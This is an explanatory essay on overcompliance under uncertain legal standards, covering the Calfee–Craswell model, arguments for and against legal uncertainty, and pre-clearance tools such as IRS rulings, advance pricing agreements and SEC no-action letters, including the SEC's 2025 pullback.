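# Safe harbors, advance rulings and no-action letters as remedies for overcompliance

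## Why do people give up things the law allows, and what tools tell them in advance?

Overcompliance means giving up activity that a rule permits in order to lower the risk of being found in breach. People do it when they are unsure what the rule prohibits and a mistake would have serious consequences. Legal tools for clarifying this in advance include advance rulings, no-action letters and safe harbors. Economists and lawyers have argued since the 1980s over how much harm uncertainty about the rules does.

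A recent example is the British cycling forum London Fixed Gear and Single Speed. Computing's *Online Safety Act's obligations spark concern among small site owners* reports that it had around 50,000 monthly users and ran on donations of a few hundred pounds a month when its administrator announced that it would close because of the Online Safety Act, the UK law that puts duties on websites where users can post. The founder's post, *this morning I've made the choice to close 300 forum sites*, put the number of users across all the forums at about 275,000 a month and set 16 March 2025 as the date for deleting the servers.

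Running a forum about bicycles is still legal under the Act, but the duties apply to forums of every size. The government deliberately left out a size threshold because it did not want to exempt small forums about suicide and self-harm (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2025).

Only part of this closure counts as overcompliance. The administrator complained of the Act's breadth, heavy penalties and personal liability, which are reasons to fear an accidental breach. But the administrator also expected to spend tens of thousands of pounds on legal and technical work, and closing because lawful operation costs too much is not overcompliance. Clearer information about the legal limit would not reopen that forum unless it also showed that complying would cost less than the administrator thought. The cost may well have been lower. In a discussion thread titled *UK Online Safety Regulations and impact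 on Forums*, an anonymous forum owner reported finishing the risk assessment in about 15 minutes and saw no reason to close. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that owners had very different ideas of what the Act required. A petition on the UK Parliament's site, *Repeal the Online Safety Act*, drew 550,137 signatures with the claim that hobby forums are shutting down because they lack the resources to comply.

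Overcompliance also differs from ordinary deterrence. A penalty is meant to deter people from doing what a rule prohibits, but it can also lead them to give up things the rule permits. A lawmaker who raises the penalty to stop more violations may therefore discourage more lawful activity too.

### How doubt changes a firm's choice

The standard account of this effect comes from Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper of the US Federal Trade Commission. They consider a firm that chooses how much of some activity to carry on. Call the amount x. It might be the risk of fire that a railroad's sparks create for the neighboring fields, or the amount of pollution from a factory. The firm gains a private benefit B(x), which rises with x at a slowing rate. Other people bear a cost L(x), which rises at a constant or growing rate. The best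 amount for society, x∗, is the one at which a little more activity adds as much cost as benefit:

B'(x∗) = L'(x∗)

(The prime marks the rate at which a quantity grows as x grows.)

The law sets a limit, z. A firm that stays at or below z pays nothing, while a firm that exceeds it pays for the whole harm, L(x), including the part it would have caused at the limit. If everyone knows z and the lawmaker has set it at x∗, the firm goes exactly to x∗, because stopping short would give up profit for no reason and going further would add more in damages than in profit.

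Now suppose the firm does not know z when it chooses. It has only a rough idea of where a court will put the limit, which Calfee and Craswell express as a probability distribution. F(x) is the chance that z lies below x, and so the chance that a firm at x will be liable. F'(x) is how fast that chance rises as the firm does a little more. The firm's expected profit is its benefit minus the chance of liability times the bill:

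P(x) = B(x) − F(x)L(x)

A small increase in x changes this profit by B'(x) − F(x)L'(x) − F'(x)L(x). To see which way the firm leans at the social optimum, put x∗ into the expression and replace B'(x∗) with L'(x∗), since the two are equal there. What remains is the test:

[1 − F(x∗)]L'(x∗) − F'(x∗)L(x∗)

If the result is positive, the firm gains by going beyond x∗, so it undercomplies. If the result is negative, the firm gains by cutting back below x∗, so it overcomplies.

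In the test, [1 − F(x∗)]L'(x∗) is the extra harm that the firm expects not to pay for, because the limit may turn out to lie above its choice. This is why a low chance of punishment weakens deterrence. F'(x∗)L(x∗) is the increase in expected liability that comes from a higher chance of being held liable. A little more activity raises that chance slightly, and a firm that is held liable pays for all the harm. A firm can therefore save a lot by cutting back slightly, even though doing so prevents very little harm.

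Overcompliance depends on a slight breach leading to a large payment, as a different damage rule shows. Suppose a violator pays only for the harm above the limit, L(x) − L(z). A firm that slightly exceeds the limit then owes almost nothing, so it gains almost nothing by making a slight breach less likely. The term F'(x∗)L(x∗) therefore drops out of the test, leaving [1 − F(x∗)]L'(x∗), which can never be negative. Under this rule, doubt produces only undercompliance, which disappears only if liability at x∗ is certain.

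Calfee and Craswell measure overcompliance against the social optimum, while the definition in this section uses the legal limit. The two measures agree when lawmakers set the limit near the optimum. If lawmakers set the limit far too loosely, a firm may give up lawful activity that society is better off without.

### A worked example

Take a firm whose activity x has benefit B(x) = 10x − x²/2 and causes harm L(x) = x²/2. The marginal benefit is 10 − x and the marginal harm is x, so the optimum is x∗ = 5, where total harm is 12.5. Suppose the firm thinks every legal limit within some range around 5 is equally likely. The ranges below differ only in width. They are all centered on 5, so a firm at 5 always faces a 50 percent chance of liability.

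| Range in which the limit may lie | Test at x∗ = 5 | What the firm chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5, and known | Not needed | 5 |
| 4.5 to 5.5 | 2.5 − 12.5 = −10 | 4.5 |
| 4 to 6 | 2.5 − 6.25 = −3.75 | About 4.4 |
| 2.5 to 7.5 | 2.5 − 2.5 = 0 | 5 |
| 1 to 9 | 2.5 − 1.56 = +0.94 | About 5.3 |

If the limit lies between 4 and 6, each extra unit of activity raises the chance of liability by 50 percentage points. Reducing activity from 5 to 4.4 cuts that chance from 50 percent to about 19 percent, which is worth more to the firm than the lost benefit. If the limit could be anywhere from 1 to 9, the same reduction would cut the chance by only about 8 percentage points, so the firm no longer finds caution worthwhile and goes past the optimum. If violators paid only for the harm above the limit, the firm would choose about 5.6 under the narrower range and about 6.1 under the wider one.

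So moderate doubt can overdeter and large doubt can underdeter, which means that partly clarifying the law can make a firm too cautious. Suppose an authority issues accurate guidance that narrows the range from 1–9 to 4–6. The firm drops from 5.3 to 4.4, going from doing too much to doing too little. Guidance that settled the limit at 5 would have corrected the error.

The point at which firms switch from overcomplying to undercomplying depends on how harm grows with activity. The test can be rearranged to show that firms overcomply whenever F'(x∗)/[1 − F(x∗)] is greater than L'(x∗)/L(x∗). Harm in the example grows with the square of activity. If it grew in proportion to activity, even the range from 1 to 9 would produce overcompliance. Calfee and Craswell study the proportional case with uncertainty that is symmetric around the optimum and peaks there. They find that firms usually overcomply,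 even though courts are equally likely to err in either direction. The exception is an optimum close to zero, where a firm owes little for a slight breach.

They also draw a lesson about penalties. Under an old rule of thumb, courts should multiply damages by one over the chance of punishment, which would mean doubling them in the example. With a limit between 4 and 6, doubling would make the overcompliance worse. To bring the firm back to 5, damages would have to be reduced to about 0.57 times their original level.

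The analysis so far assumes a firm that cares only about its average profit. Calfee and Craswell show that risk aversion increases the incentive to overcomply, which matters for a volunteer who faces personal liability. In the cases above, the firm never shuts down, because it can always retreat to a level of conduct for which no court would hold it liable. But a forum owner may close if they see no such level or face a fixed cost just for staying open.

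The pattern has some experimental support. In a laboratory experiment, Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016), in *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, found that people overcomplied, choosing too little activity, only when a limit was slightly unpredictable. As the unpredictability grew, they chose too much. However, participants moved a slider and saw the payoffs for each position in numbers and graphs, so they knew far more about the consequences of their choices than a forum owner does under the Online Safety Act. Evidence from outside the laboratory was scarce for a long time. Davis (2017), in *The Concept of Legal Uncertainty*, found much theory about the consequences of legal uncertainty but virtually no empirical analysis.

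### When uncertainty is harmless or useful

Calfee and Craswell treat all firms as identical. Much of the case for tolerating legal doubt begins by dropping that assumption.

Lang (2016), in *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, assumes that firms differ in how much they gain from an action and that the authority cannot observe the gain. His example is a European competition rule that exempts certain agreements between firms whose market shares are below 30 percent. Firms cannot predict exactly how the European Commission will measure their shares. A firm at 25 percent runs some risk of a penalty, so it goes ahead only if it gains a lot from the agreement. A firm at 35 percent has some chance of escaping a penalty, so it also goes ahead if the agreement is valuable enough. Uncertainty therefore deters some lawful agreements of low value and allows some unlawful ones of high value.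 Lang proves that the combined effect raises welfare if the authority has chosen its threshold well.

His result depends on the firm's private gain being a good guide to the value of what it gives up. That gain is a poor guide for a forum that runs on donations, because the owner gains little and the users gain a lot. A screen of this kind would therefore remove activity that most people would want to keep.

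A different argument starts from the fact that courts usually ask everyone to take the care that would be reasonable for an average person, though care is easier for some people than for others. When everyone knows the standard, people who find care easy and people who find it hard all take exactly the required amount, which is called bunching. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2026), in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, argue that uncertainty about the standard breaks up the bunching in two ways. First, a little more care always lowers the risk of liability a little, so people who find care easy take more of it. Second, people guess at the standard partly from their own situation, so someone who finds care easy tends to assume that others do too, and expects courts to require a lot.

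In a numerical illustration from a 2024 version of their paper, Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci add doubt to a known standard. As in the worked example, a little doubt, the kind that remains when a rule is nearly clear, is harmful. The total cost of accidents and precautions rises at first because people take too much care. With more doubt it falls almost to the ideal level, and with still more it climbs back above where it started. These figures rest on particular assumptions about costs, and incentives improve only for people whose costs are at the extremes, while they get worse for people in the middle.

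Whether doubt hurts the firm itself is a separate matter, and the answer turns on how the authority enforces. Baker and Raskolnikov (2017), in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, find that firms without any dislike of risk do not mind uncertainty about inspection rates that comes from changing budgets, or about the size of a penalty for reasons unrelated to the case. Such a firm looks only at the average. (Real people may differ. An experiment by Baker, Harel and Kugler (2004), in *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*, suggested that an uncertain penalty deters more than a certain one of the same average size.)

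Uncertainty about a legal limit is worse for firms if the authority concentrates on the most serious violations. Baker and Raskolnikov give the example of a feedlot that must keep animal waste out of rivers. Suppose it captures half of its waste, and each percentage point by which it falls short of the requirement adds one percentage point to the chance of enforcement. If the regulator is equally likely to require 40 or 60 percent, the feedlot falls 10 points short half the time, so the chance of enforcement is 5 percent. If the regulator is equally likely to require 10 or 90 percent, the chance rises to 20 percent, although the average requirement is still 50 percent. The risk rises because a larger shortfall makes enforcement more likely, and the feedlot gains nothing from exceeding the requirement by a wide margin. Penalties that grow with the size of the violation have the same effect.

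Baker and Raskolnikov connect this with an accounting firm's survey of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions, in which three quarters said they would accept higher taxes in return for more clarity about acceptable tax planning. Saying yes did not commit them to paying more, and governments were rewriting international tax rules at the time, so the share may overstate how many businesses would pay for clarity when the rules are more stable. Firms' dislike of uncertainty does not refute Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci or Lang either, since a firm can lose from uncertainty while society gains.

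Baker and Raskolnikov's most surprising result is that firms that act only with permission can prefer more legal uncertainty. They assume a cautious regulator, who readily approves plans that clear the legal requirement by a wide margin but seldom approves those that clear it narrowly. If the feedlot example is reversed, so that the chance of approval equals the margin by which the plan exceeds the requirement, that chance is 5 percent when the requirement could be 40 or 60 percent, and 20 percent when it could be 10 or 90 percent. They concede that such caution is difficult to prove for the US tax and securities agencies, and they rely on private conversations with former officials.

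If they are right, the finding is a stronger argument against cautious regulators than for legal uncertainty. A regulator who refuses lawful plans because they are close to the legal limit imposes overcompliance on the people who ask, through the procedure that should relieve them of it.

The case for leaving a rule vague is strongest where one blunt standard covers very different people, the doubt is substantial, and those who hold back give up little that anyone else values. It is weak where a nearly clear rule carries a heavy penalty for a slight breach. *Probabilistic Compliance* (Raskolnikov 2017) adds a reason to favor clarity, which is that less uncertainty tends to bring both more compliant behavior and larger private gains.

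### Three tools for answering in advance

The authority is the body that enforces a rule or answers questions about it, and the applicant is the person or firm that asks about a planned activity. Pre-clearance is any procedure by which an applicant learns before acting whether the law permits a specific plan.

An advance ruling is an authority's answer on how the law applies to one applicant's stated plan. Tax authorities issue many of them, and the US version is called a private letter ruling. In a no-action letter, an agency's staff write that they would not recommend enforcement if the applicant carries out the plan as described. The best-known examples come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A safe harbor is a general rule that treats anyone who meets its conditions as compliant, with no application needed. Conduct outside those conditions may still be legal. The European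 exemption for firms with market shares below 30 percent works roughly this way.

| Tool | Who answers | For one plan or for all | Whom the answer binds | Can it be withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance ruling | The authority | One applicant's stated plan | Usually the authority | Depends on the legal system, especially for steps already taken |
| No-action letter | The agency's staff | One described plan | Strictly nobody: the staff state what they would recommend | Yes, if the staff change their view |
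| Safe harbor | The legislature or authority that writes the rule | Everyone who meets the conditions | The authority, while the rule stands | Only by changing the rule |

The tools remove different parts of the doubt. In the worked example, a ruling that approves a plan at x = 5 removes that firm's risk at that level but doesn't reveal where the limit lies. The firm's competitors learn little unless the authority publishes its reasoning. A safe harbor at 4.5 protects every firm up to that point but leaves the range above it as uncertain as before. With a limit somewhere between 4 and 6, the firm would move from about 4.4 to 4.5, still short of the optimum. A clear rule also doesn't settle the facts it applies to. Lang's firms, for example, cannot predict how the Commission will measure their market shares. An individual answer helps only those who ask for one, and asking has its own drawbacks.

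Actual schemes often mix these features. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) offers informal guidance to businesses that want to cooperate on environmental goals but fear that competition law forbids it. The guidance is meant to keep legal uncertainty from blocking such agreements, according to *UK competition regulator issues first informal guidance on sustainability collaborations*, a note by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The CMA issued its first informal guidance in December 2023 to the Fairtrade Foundation, which wanted supermarkets to commit to buying additional Fairtrade bananas, coffee or cocoa on long-term contracts. The CMA replied that the plan was unlikely to raise competition concerns.

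That wording is close to a no-action letter, but the CMA also makes a firmer promise. Ashurst's note *CMA publishes informal guidance under Green Agreements Guidance* explains that the CMA will not fine parties for carrying out an agreement they discussed with it, or seek to disqualify their directors, if it raised no concerns or they addressed the ones it raised. The CMA also usually publishes a summary of the plan and its assessment, which gives guidance to others with similar plans.

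The reassurance has conditions. The CMA's second answer concerned a plan by the environmental charity WWF-UK for supermarkets to push their suppliers toward net zero targets. The CMA expected to take no enforcement action, but it told the retailers to take account of feedback from suppliers and to return if they received credible evidence of significant concerns, according to HSF Kramer's *CMA publishes informal guidance on WWF-UK climate change agreement* (2024).

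A guardian AI is a hypothetical AI with overwhelming power that prevents a short list of harms and leaves all other decisions to people. The same problem would be extreme under such an AI, because people unsure where its prohibitions end might avoid even things it allows. Could it tell people in advance what it permits without ending up deciding everything for them or being manipulated by those who ask?

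## How does a tax ruling work, and why do few taxpayers ask for one?

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, issues private letter rulings to taxpayers who ask in writing. The IRS publishes the rules for 2026 in its *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025). For example, a manufacturer might want to give its shareholders the stock of a subsidiary, a deal known as a spin-off. If the deal meets the conditions in the tax code, nobody owes tax on it. Otherwise, the manufacturer has a taxable gain and its shareholders have taxable income.

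### From request to ruling

The manufacturer first has to find out whether the IRS will answer its question. The IRS does not rule on hypothetical situations or alternative versions of a plan, so the company must settle on one design before asking. The IRS also generally refuses "comfort" rulings, which would only confirm what published law already makes clear, though spin-offs and some other corporate deals are exempt from that restriction. It ordinarily won't answer a trade association that asks on behalf of its members.

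Each year the IRS also publishes a list of subjects on which it ordinarily won't rule, in some cases because the answer depends too heavily on facts. The IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2026) contains a separate list for international tax. Even if a subject is on neither list, the IRS can refuse a request for lack of resources.

These exclusions limit how much rulings can reduce overcompliance. A taxpayer who is nervous about a rule the IRS considers clear usually can't get a ruling, and a taxpayer whose doubt is about facts often can't either. Rulings are mainly for open questions of law about a plan that is nearly ready to carry out.

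The manufacturer can meet with IRS officials before applying, but only if it identifies itself and intends to apply. Nothing the officials say at the meeting binds the IRS. If the manufacturer then doesn't apply, the IRS may tell the officials who would examine the company's tax return what the meeting was about and what the IRS thinks of the issue.

The request must contain a complete statement of the facts, the business reasons for the deal and copies of the relevant contracts. The company must give its own view of the tax result and the legal authorities that support it, and the IRS strongly encourages it to discuss any contrary authorities. A company officer with personal knowledge of the facts signs under penalty of perjury. The IRS estimates that the paperwork takes 80 hours on average.

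The standard fee is $43,700, payable in advance and generally nonrefundable. Taxpayers with gross income below $400,000 pay $3,450, and those with $400,000 or more but less than $10 million pay $9,775.

An official contacts the company within 21 days of the request reaching the right branch. When possible, the official says whether the branch will recommend a favorable ruling, an unfavorable one or none at all. If a favorable ruling looks unlikely, the official can point out minor changes that would help, but won't redesign the deal. The company has a right to one conference, where officials explain their tentative decision. It can't record the meeting, and it has no right to appeal the branch's decision to a more senior official.

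Before issuing the ruling, the branch tells the company whether it will be favorable. If it won't be, the company has ten days to withdraw its request. If the company withdraws, the IRS doesn't issue the ruling, but it keeps the papers and generally notifies the officials who would examine the company's return, sometimes adding its views. It generally doesn't notify them if the company states in writing that it has abandoned the deal, or if the IRS had not yet formed an unfavorable opinion. Withdrawing therefore gives little protection to a company that still plans to do the deal.

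If the ruling is favorable, the company completes the spin-off and attaches a copy of the ruling to its tax return. The branch also sends a copy directly to the examining office. Examiners check that the company described the facts accurately and carried out the deal substantially as proposed. If they think the ruling is wrong, they must refer the matter to the office that issued it rather than overrule it themselves. The IRS can revoke a ruling, but usually not retroactively if the taxpayer gave accurate facts and relied on it in good faith.

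The IRS also releases the ruling to the public after deleting names and other identifying details. Other companies can read it but may not rely on it, even for an identical deal.

### How few taxpayers ask

Tax scholars and practitioners have long regarded advance rulings as indispensable, and governments have widely adopted them. In a 1988 survey, seven of 20 OECD countries had no ruling procedure, but by 2005 only two of 30 had none.

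American taxpayers nevertheless seldom ask for rulings. Givati (2009), in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty*, counted 5,782 private letter rulings in 1981 and 1,436 in 2007. In 2007 taxpayers filed 30,869 tax cases in court and 79,479 appeals within the IRS, which suggests that they often disagreed with the IRS about what they owed.

That comparison probably exaggerates the puzzle. Some of those disputes depend on evidence, such as whether a taxpayer can prove an expense, so a ruling could not have settled them in advance. Givati also counts rulings issued rather than requests made. For 2002 to 2006 he obtained both figures. Taxpayers made an average of 1,652 requests a year and the IRS published 1,332 rulings. The IRS attributed the difference, about one request in five, to withdrawals. Without similar figures for the 1980s, it is hard to tell how much of the long decline came from fewer requests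 and how much from more refusals or withdrawals.

The paperwork estimate in the IRS rules for 2026 is 3,956 respondents a year. This is only a rough guide to the current use of rulings because it also covers determination letters, a simpler kind of answer that IRS field offices give when the law is already settled. Even so, it is well below the number of letter rulings in 1981.

Givati doubts that cost does much to explain why few taxpayers request rulings. The IRS charged nothing until 1987 and no more than $600 until 1990, yet the number of rulings had already fallen to 3,920 by 1989. From 1993 to 2006 the number stayed roughly constant. He also points out that taxpayers usually pay for tax advice whether or not they request a ruling, so only the additional work counts as a cost of asking. Delay matters too, since a ruling rarely took less than 90 days and a complex one could take up to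 a year, but the early call from the branch often revealed the likely answer much sooner.

His argument about fees may be weaker now, because the standard fee has more than quadrupled from $10,000 in 2007, before adjusting for inflation.

### When asking pays

A small example shows why someone might not ask even if asking were cheap. Suppose a plan is worth B = 10 to the applicant, and there is a chance p that the law forbids it. An applicant who acts without asking faces a chance q that the authority will detect the plan. If the authority detects it and the law forbids it, the applicant pays a sanction of S = 50. Asking costs c = 1, and an applicant who asks goes ahead only if the answer is favorable. On average, the choices are worth:

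- acting without asking: B − pqS
- asking first: (1 − p)B − c
- abstaining: 0

The table shows the results when the chance that the law forbids the plan is 30 percent.

| Chance of detection (q) | Acting | Asking | Abstaining | Best choice | Best choice if asking were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 6 | 0 | Ask | Abstain |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 0 | Ask | Act |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 6 | 0 | Act | Act |

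When detection is certain, the ruling prevents overcompliance, because the applicant would otherwise have dropped a plan that was probably lawful. When the chance of detection is one half, the applicant would have gone ahead without a ruling, so there is no overcompliance to prevent. The ruling then benefits the public by stopping the plan if the law forbids it. When the chance is one in ten, the applicant doesn't ask for a ruling. In this example, asking becomes worthwhile once the chance of detection passes about 27 percent, but people would drop the plan without a ruling only if the chance were above about 67 percent.

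Subtracting the value of acting from the value of asking gives the condition for preferring to ask:

p(qS − B) > c

The part in brackets is the average loss from carrying out a forbidden plan. If it is negative, the plan is profitable on average even when the applicant knows it is forbidden, so there is no point in paying to find out. This happens in the last row, where the expected sanction for a forbidden plan is 5 and its benefit is 10.

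The example assumes that the authority's answer is accurate, that the applicant obeys an unfavorable one, and that asking doesn't affect the applicant's other affairs. It also assumes that the applicant cares only about the average result. Someone who dislikes risk would be more willing both to ask and to abstain.

Tax differs from the example because an unfavorable ruling seldom forbids anything. The taxpayer can still go ahead with the plan but will owe more tax. Suppose the disputed tax is 8 on a plan worth 10. Leaving aside interest and penalties, a taxpayer who acts without asking and loses in an audit pays the same 8 that would have been due after an unfavorable ruling, so asking only makes a possible payment certain. Asking becomes useful when the extra tax would make the plan not worth doing, or when the taxpayer would also face a serious penalty.

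This fits a pattern Givati reports. In 2007 the IRS issued 123 rulings on tax-free spin-offs and on transactions by private foundations. Mistakes in these areas can have severe consequences, and a failed spin-off can even lead shareholders to sue the management, so Givati expects taxpayers to ask for a ruling first.

### What a taxpayer gives away by asking

Givati gives five strategic reasons not to ask for a ruling. The simplest is that the IRS will probably never examine the plan unless the taxpayer asks. It audited 1.03 percent of individual returns and 1.24 percent of corporate returns in 2007, while a request guarantees that an official will inspect the plan. If the chance of detection in the example were 1 percent, acting without a ruling would be worth 9.85 and asking for one would be worth 6.

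This reason doesn't apply to the largest companies. In 2004 the IRS audited all large corporations in several industries, and large corporations held 90 percent of corporate assets. But auditors don't notice every questionable item in a complicated return, and Givati's second reason is that asking for a ruling draws their attention to one. Both reasons still apply under the 2026 rules, because a taxpayer can't ask anonymously and the examining office receives a copy of the ruling.

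The other reasons concern the quality of the answer, which the example assumed was accurate. Specialists in the IRS's national office write the rulings, while less expert staff in local offices conduct the audits. Givati argues that taxpayers prefer the less expert staff because they can keep quiet about a mistake in their favor and appeal one that goes against them. This seems too simple, because appeals take time and money, so a taxpayer with a sound but unusual plan may well prefer a specialist who will understand it.

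Publication is another reason few taxpayers ask for a ruling. Until the mid-1970s the IRS kept its rulings private, but it lost two freedom of information cases and has released them since 1977. Although other taxpayers can't formally rely on them, lawyers cite them and courts sometimes use them as evidence of the IRS's position. A generous ruling can therefore cost the IRS revenue from many taxpayers, while a generous audit decision is known only to the auditor and the taxpayer involved. Givati concludes that the IRS will be stricter in rulings than in audits.

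If he is right, the authority will refuse some lawful plans too. Suppose the law forbids 30 percent of plans but a cautious authority turns down half of them, including all the forbidden ones. The value of asking in the example drops from 6 to 4, and the authority refuses two of every seven lawful plans. Baker and Raskolnikov's cautious regulator produces this kind of overcompliance. Anyone designing a ruling system also faces a dilemma, because publishing the answers helps people who didn't ask but gives the authority a reason to be less generous to those who did.

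Givati's last reason not to ask for a ruling is that going ahead with the deal first can strengthen the taxpayer's bargaining position. In his example, a deal earns $100,000 before tax, and the tax on it is either $20,000 or $80,000. There is an 80 percent chance that a court would choose the higher figure, so the expected tax is $68,000. The taxpayer could instead do another deal that earns $40,000 after tax.

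If the taxpayer asks and the IRS rules that the tax is $80,000, the taxpayer switches to the other deal, because doing the first one and fighting in court would bring only $32,000 on average. A taxpayer who has already done the deal can no longer switch. Fighting still brings $32,000 on average, while paying the $80,000 leaves only $20,000, so the taxpayer fights. If the IRS doesn't want the case to set a precedent, it may then accept the lower tax. This argument works only if the IRS is reluctant to go to court, which is far from obvious when it has an 80 percent chance of winning.

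One reason to ask is that a ruling removes the risk of a penalty, but Givati thinks that risk is small when the law is truly uncertain. The civil penalty is 20 percent of the unpaid tax, and a taxpayer can often avoid it by showing good faith, for instance by having relied on a lawyer or accountant. With a 20 percent penalty, losing would cost the applicant in the example 12, made up of a tax of 10 and a penalty of 2. Acting without a ruling would then be worth 6.4 even if detection were certain, slightly more than asking for one.

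The remaining reason to ask for a ruling is that the request can work as a threat to drop the deal. Suppose the other deal in Givati's example would bring the IRS only $10,000 in tax. If the IRS insists on $80,000, the taxpayer switches deals and the IRS collects $10,000. If it agrees to the low figure, it collects $20,000. So the same taxpayer might do better by asking for a ruling or by going ahead without one, depending on whether the IRS is more worried about losing the deal or about losing in court.

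Givati argues that the reasons against asking for a ruling usually outweigh the reasons for it, but he doesn't measure how much each reason matters to real taxpayers. Several of his reasons assume that the IRS considers revenue when it interprets the law. He cites its public statements about the money that enforcement brings in, and a government report in which many employees believed that enforcement results affected their evaluations, although the law forbids using them that way. That evidence is more about enforcement staff than about the lawyers who write rulings. The low chance of detection is the strongest part of his explanation because it doesn't depend on that assumption.

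### The people who would otherwise give up

Givati describes a taxpayer who will probably carry out the plan anyway and would rather the IRS didn't look at it. A taxpayer who overcomplies would drop the plan without a ruling. By asking for one, they don't lose a good chance of escaping notice, because the IRS would have had nothing to notice. They also give up no bargaining advantage, because they weren't going to act first.

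These taxpayers are deterred mainly by the cost of asking and the chance of a wrongly unfavorable answer. Asking is worthwhile only if (1 − p)B, the plan's value times the chance of a favorable answer, is greater than c, the cost of asking. With a 30 percent chance of an unfavorable answer, the plan must be worth more than about $62,000 to justify the standard fee alone, or about $4,900 to justify the lowest fee. Professional help and the hours of paperwork raise both thresholds.

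The fee may matter a good deal for overcompliance even if Givati is right that it explains little of the overall shortage of rulings. His yearly totals can't show how many small, lawful plans people dropped. Cautious people may also worry that a request will draw attention to the rest of their affairs, because it describes their business and the examining office learns of it.

This helps explain why so few taxpayers ask for rulings, even though most businesses in the survey that Baker and Raskolnikov cite said they would pay for more clarity. A ruling settles just one question about one plan, after a wait, and only if the IRS agrees to answer.

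### Advance pricing agreements

Multinational companies can get a longer-lasting answer on what price one part of a group should charge another across a border, a particularly contentious question. By choosing these prices, a group can move its profit to a country with low taxes. Tax authorities therefore require the price that two independent companies would have agreed on, known as the arm's length price. Often no comparable sale exists, so nobody knows exactly what that price is. If two countries disagree, both may tax the same profit.

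In an advance pricing agreement, which the IRS introduced in 1991, a company and the tax authority agree on a pricing method before the transactions take place. The company discloses details of its business and proposes a method, and the two sides negotiate. The IRS then can't challenge the company's prices for several years, as long as the company keeps to the agreement.

Transfer pricing can involve large sums. In 2006 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline settled a dispute over its transfer prices for $3.4 billion, and the 7,500 largest foreign companies under US corporate control alone reported receipts of $2.3 trillion in 2002. Yet the IRS received only 58 applications in 1995. The number later rose, but Givati considers it small compared with the thousands of pricing cases that arise each year.

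These agreements offer a partial test of his argument about precedent. The IRS does not publish them, and a 1999 change in the law confirmed that they are confidential. Other companies therefore cannot cite a generous agreement, yet companies still rarely used the procedure. That suggests publication is not the main reason taxpayers avoid rulings, although pricing agreements differ from rulings in other ways, especially in how long they take. The median wait for an agreement in 2006 was 28 months.

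Most of Givati's other reasons also apply here. A company that applies shows a specialist team its pricing, along with other details of its business that an ordinary audit might have missed. Avoiding penalties is again a weak reason to apply, since a survey found that US authorities imposed them in only 12 percent of the audits that led to an adjustment.

The application fee has also gone up. An original application cost $50,000 when Givati wrote, and the IRS now charges $121,600, or $57,500 for a small case. The increase hardly matters to a company with billions at stake, but it might matter to a smaller exporter. Givati predicted that applications would not grow significantly even if the IRS made the process faster. His own figures, which end in 2007, are slightly at odds with that prediction, because applications had already been rising for several years.

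## What is a no-action letter worth, and what happened when the SEC stopped issuing most of one kind?

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the sale of shares and other investments, along with much of what public companies send to their shareholders. A company that fears a plan might break an SEC rule can write to the agency's staff. The company's lawyers describe the plan, identify the rule and explain why they think the plan complies. If the staff are satisfied, they reply with a no-action letter, though they are free not to reply.

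In a recent no-action letter, SEC staff accepted, on certain conditions, programs in which individual shareholders authorize the company to vote their shares the way management recommends, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026). In such letters, the staff state only that they would not recommend enforcement on the facts given to them, and a company that ignores the conditions can't count on the letter. The law firm describes the letter as approving the programs, and lawyers often talk about no-action letters this way, though approval implies more than the staff promise.

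### Why companies wanted a letter that binds nobody

A no-action letter offers weaker legal protection than a tax ruling, which usually binds the IRS. The SEC's commissioners can bring an enforcement case despite a letter from their staff. A court can also read the rule differently, and a private plaintiff can still sue. Even so, a letter can be very valuable in practice, as the letters on shareholder proposals show.

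Before its annual meeting, a public company sends shareholders a proxy statement, which sets out the matters they can vote on. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, a shareholder who owns enough stock can have a proposal included in it. Most of these proposals are requests that the company can ignore even if they win a majority. The company must include a proposal unless one of 13 grounds for exclusion applies. Some grounds are procedural, such as a missed deadline or a failure to prove ownership of the shares. Others are open to argument, such as whether the proposal interferes with the company's ordinary business.

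Suppose a pension fund submits a shareholder proposal asking a retailer to report on the deforestation risks of its own-brand products, and the retailer wants to leave the proposal out of its proxy statement. The retailer must give the SEC and the fund its reasons at least 80 days before it files the statement. Until late 2025, companies usually also requested a no-action letter, and the SEC staff replied that they either agreed with the company or did not. If the staff did not agree, the retailer in effect had to include the proposal or risk an enforcement action, as Mondaq's *SEC Reshapes Shareholder Proposal Review* explains.

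The retailer did not have to ask for the staff's agreement. But the rule puts the burden of justifying an exclusion on the company, which according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer led many companies to request the staff's assurance.

A favorable letter usually ended the matter. Gerber and Gim, in *The 2026 Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Experience and Takeaways for the 2027 Season*, write that companies, investors and proxy advisers (firms that recommend how investors should vote) accepted the outcome, even when investors wanted to vote on the proposal. The letter therefore protected a company's reputation as well as making enforcement unlikely. Lawsuits were rare because they were expensive and slow, and there is little time between when a proposal is submitted and when the proxy statement is printed. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule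 14a-8 Process* counts fewer than 30 lawsuits in 50 years.

So the letter was valuable mainly because everyone treated a nonbinding opinion as final. It was also cheap compared with a lawsuit.

Companies that never applied for a letter benefited too. The letters are public, and many proposals resemble earlier ones, so a company's lawyers can look up how the staff answered a similar request. The applicant has less of an advantage over other companies than it would with a tax ruling, because a no-action letter isn't a binding promise even to the applicant. The applicant's main advantage is that the staff have considered its own facts.

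### The staff step back

On 17 November 2025 the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, whose staff wrote these letters, announced that it would stop giving its views on most requests to exclude shareholder proposals. The policy covered the 2026 season of annual shareholder meetings (the proxy season), defined as October 2025 through September 2026. The SEC (2025) cited a long government shutdown, a backlog of other filings and the large body of existing guidance. The staff would still answer requests based on one ground, that state law makes the proposal an improper subject for shareholders to act on.

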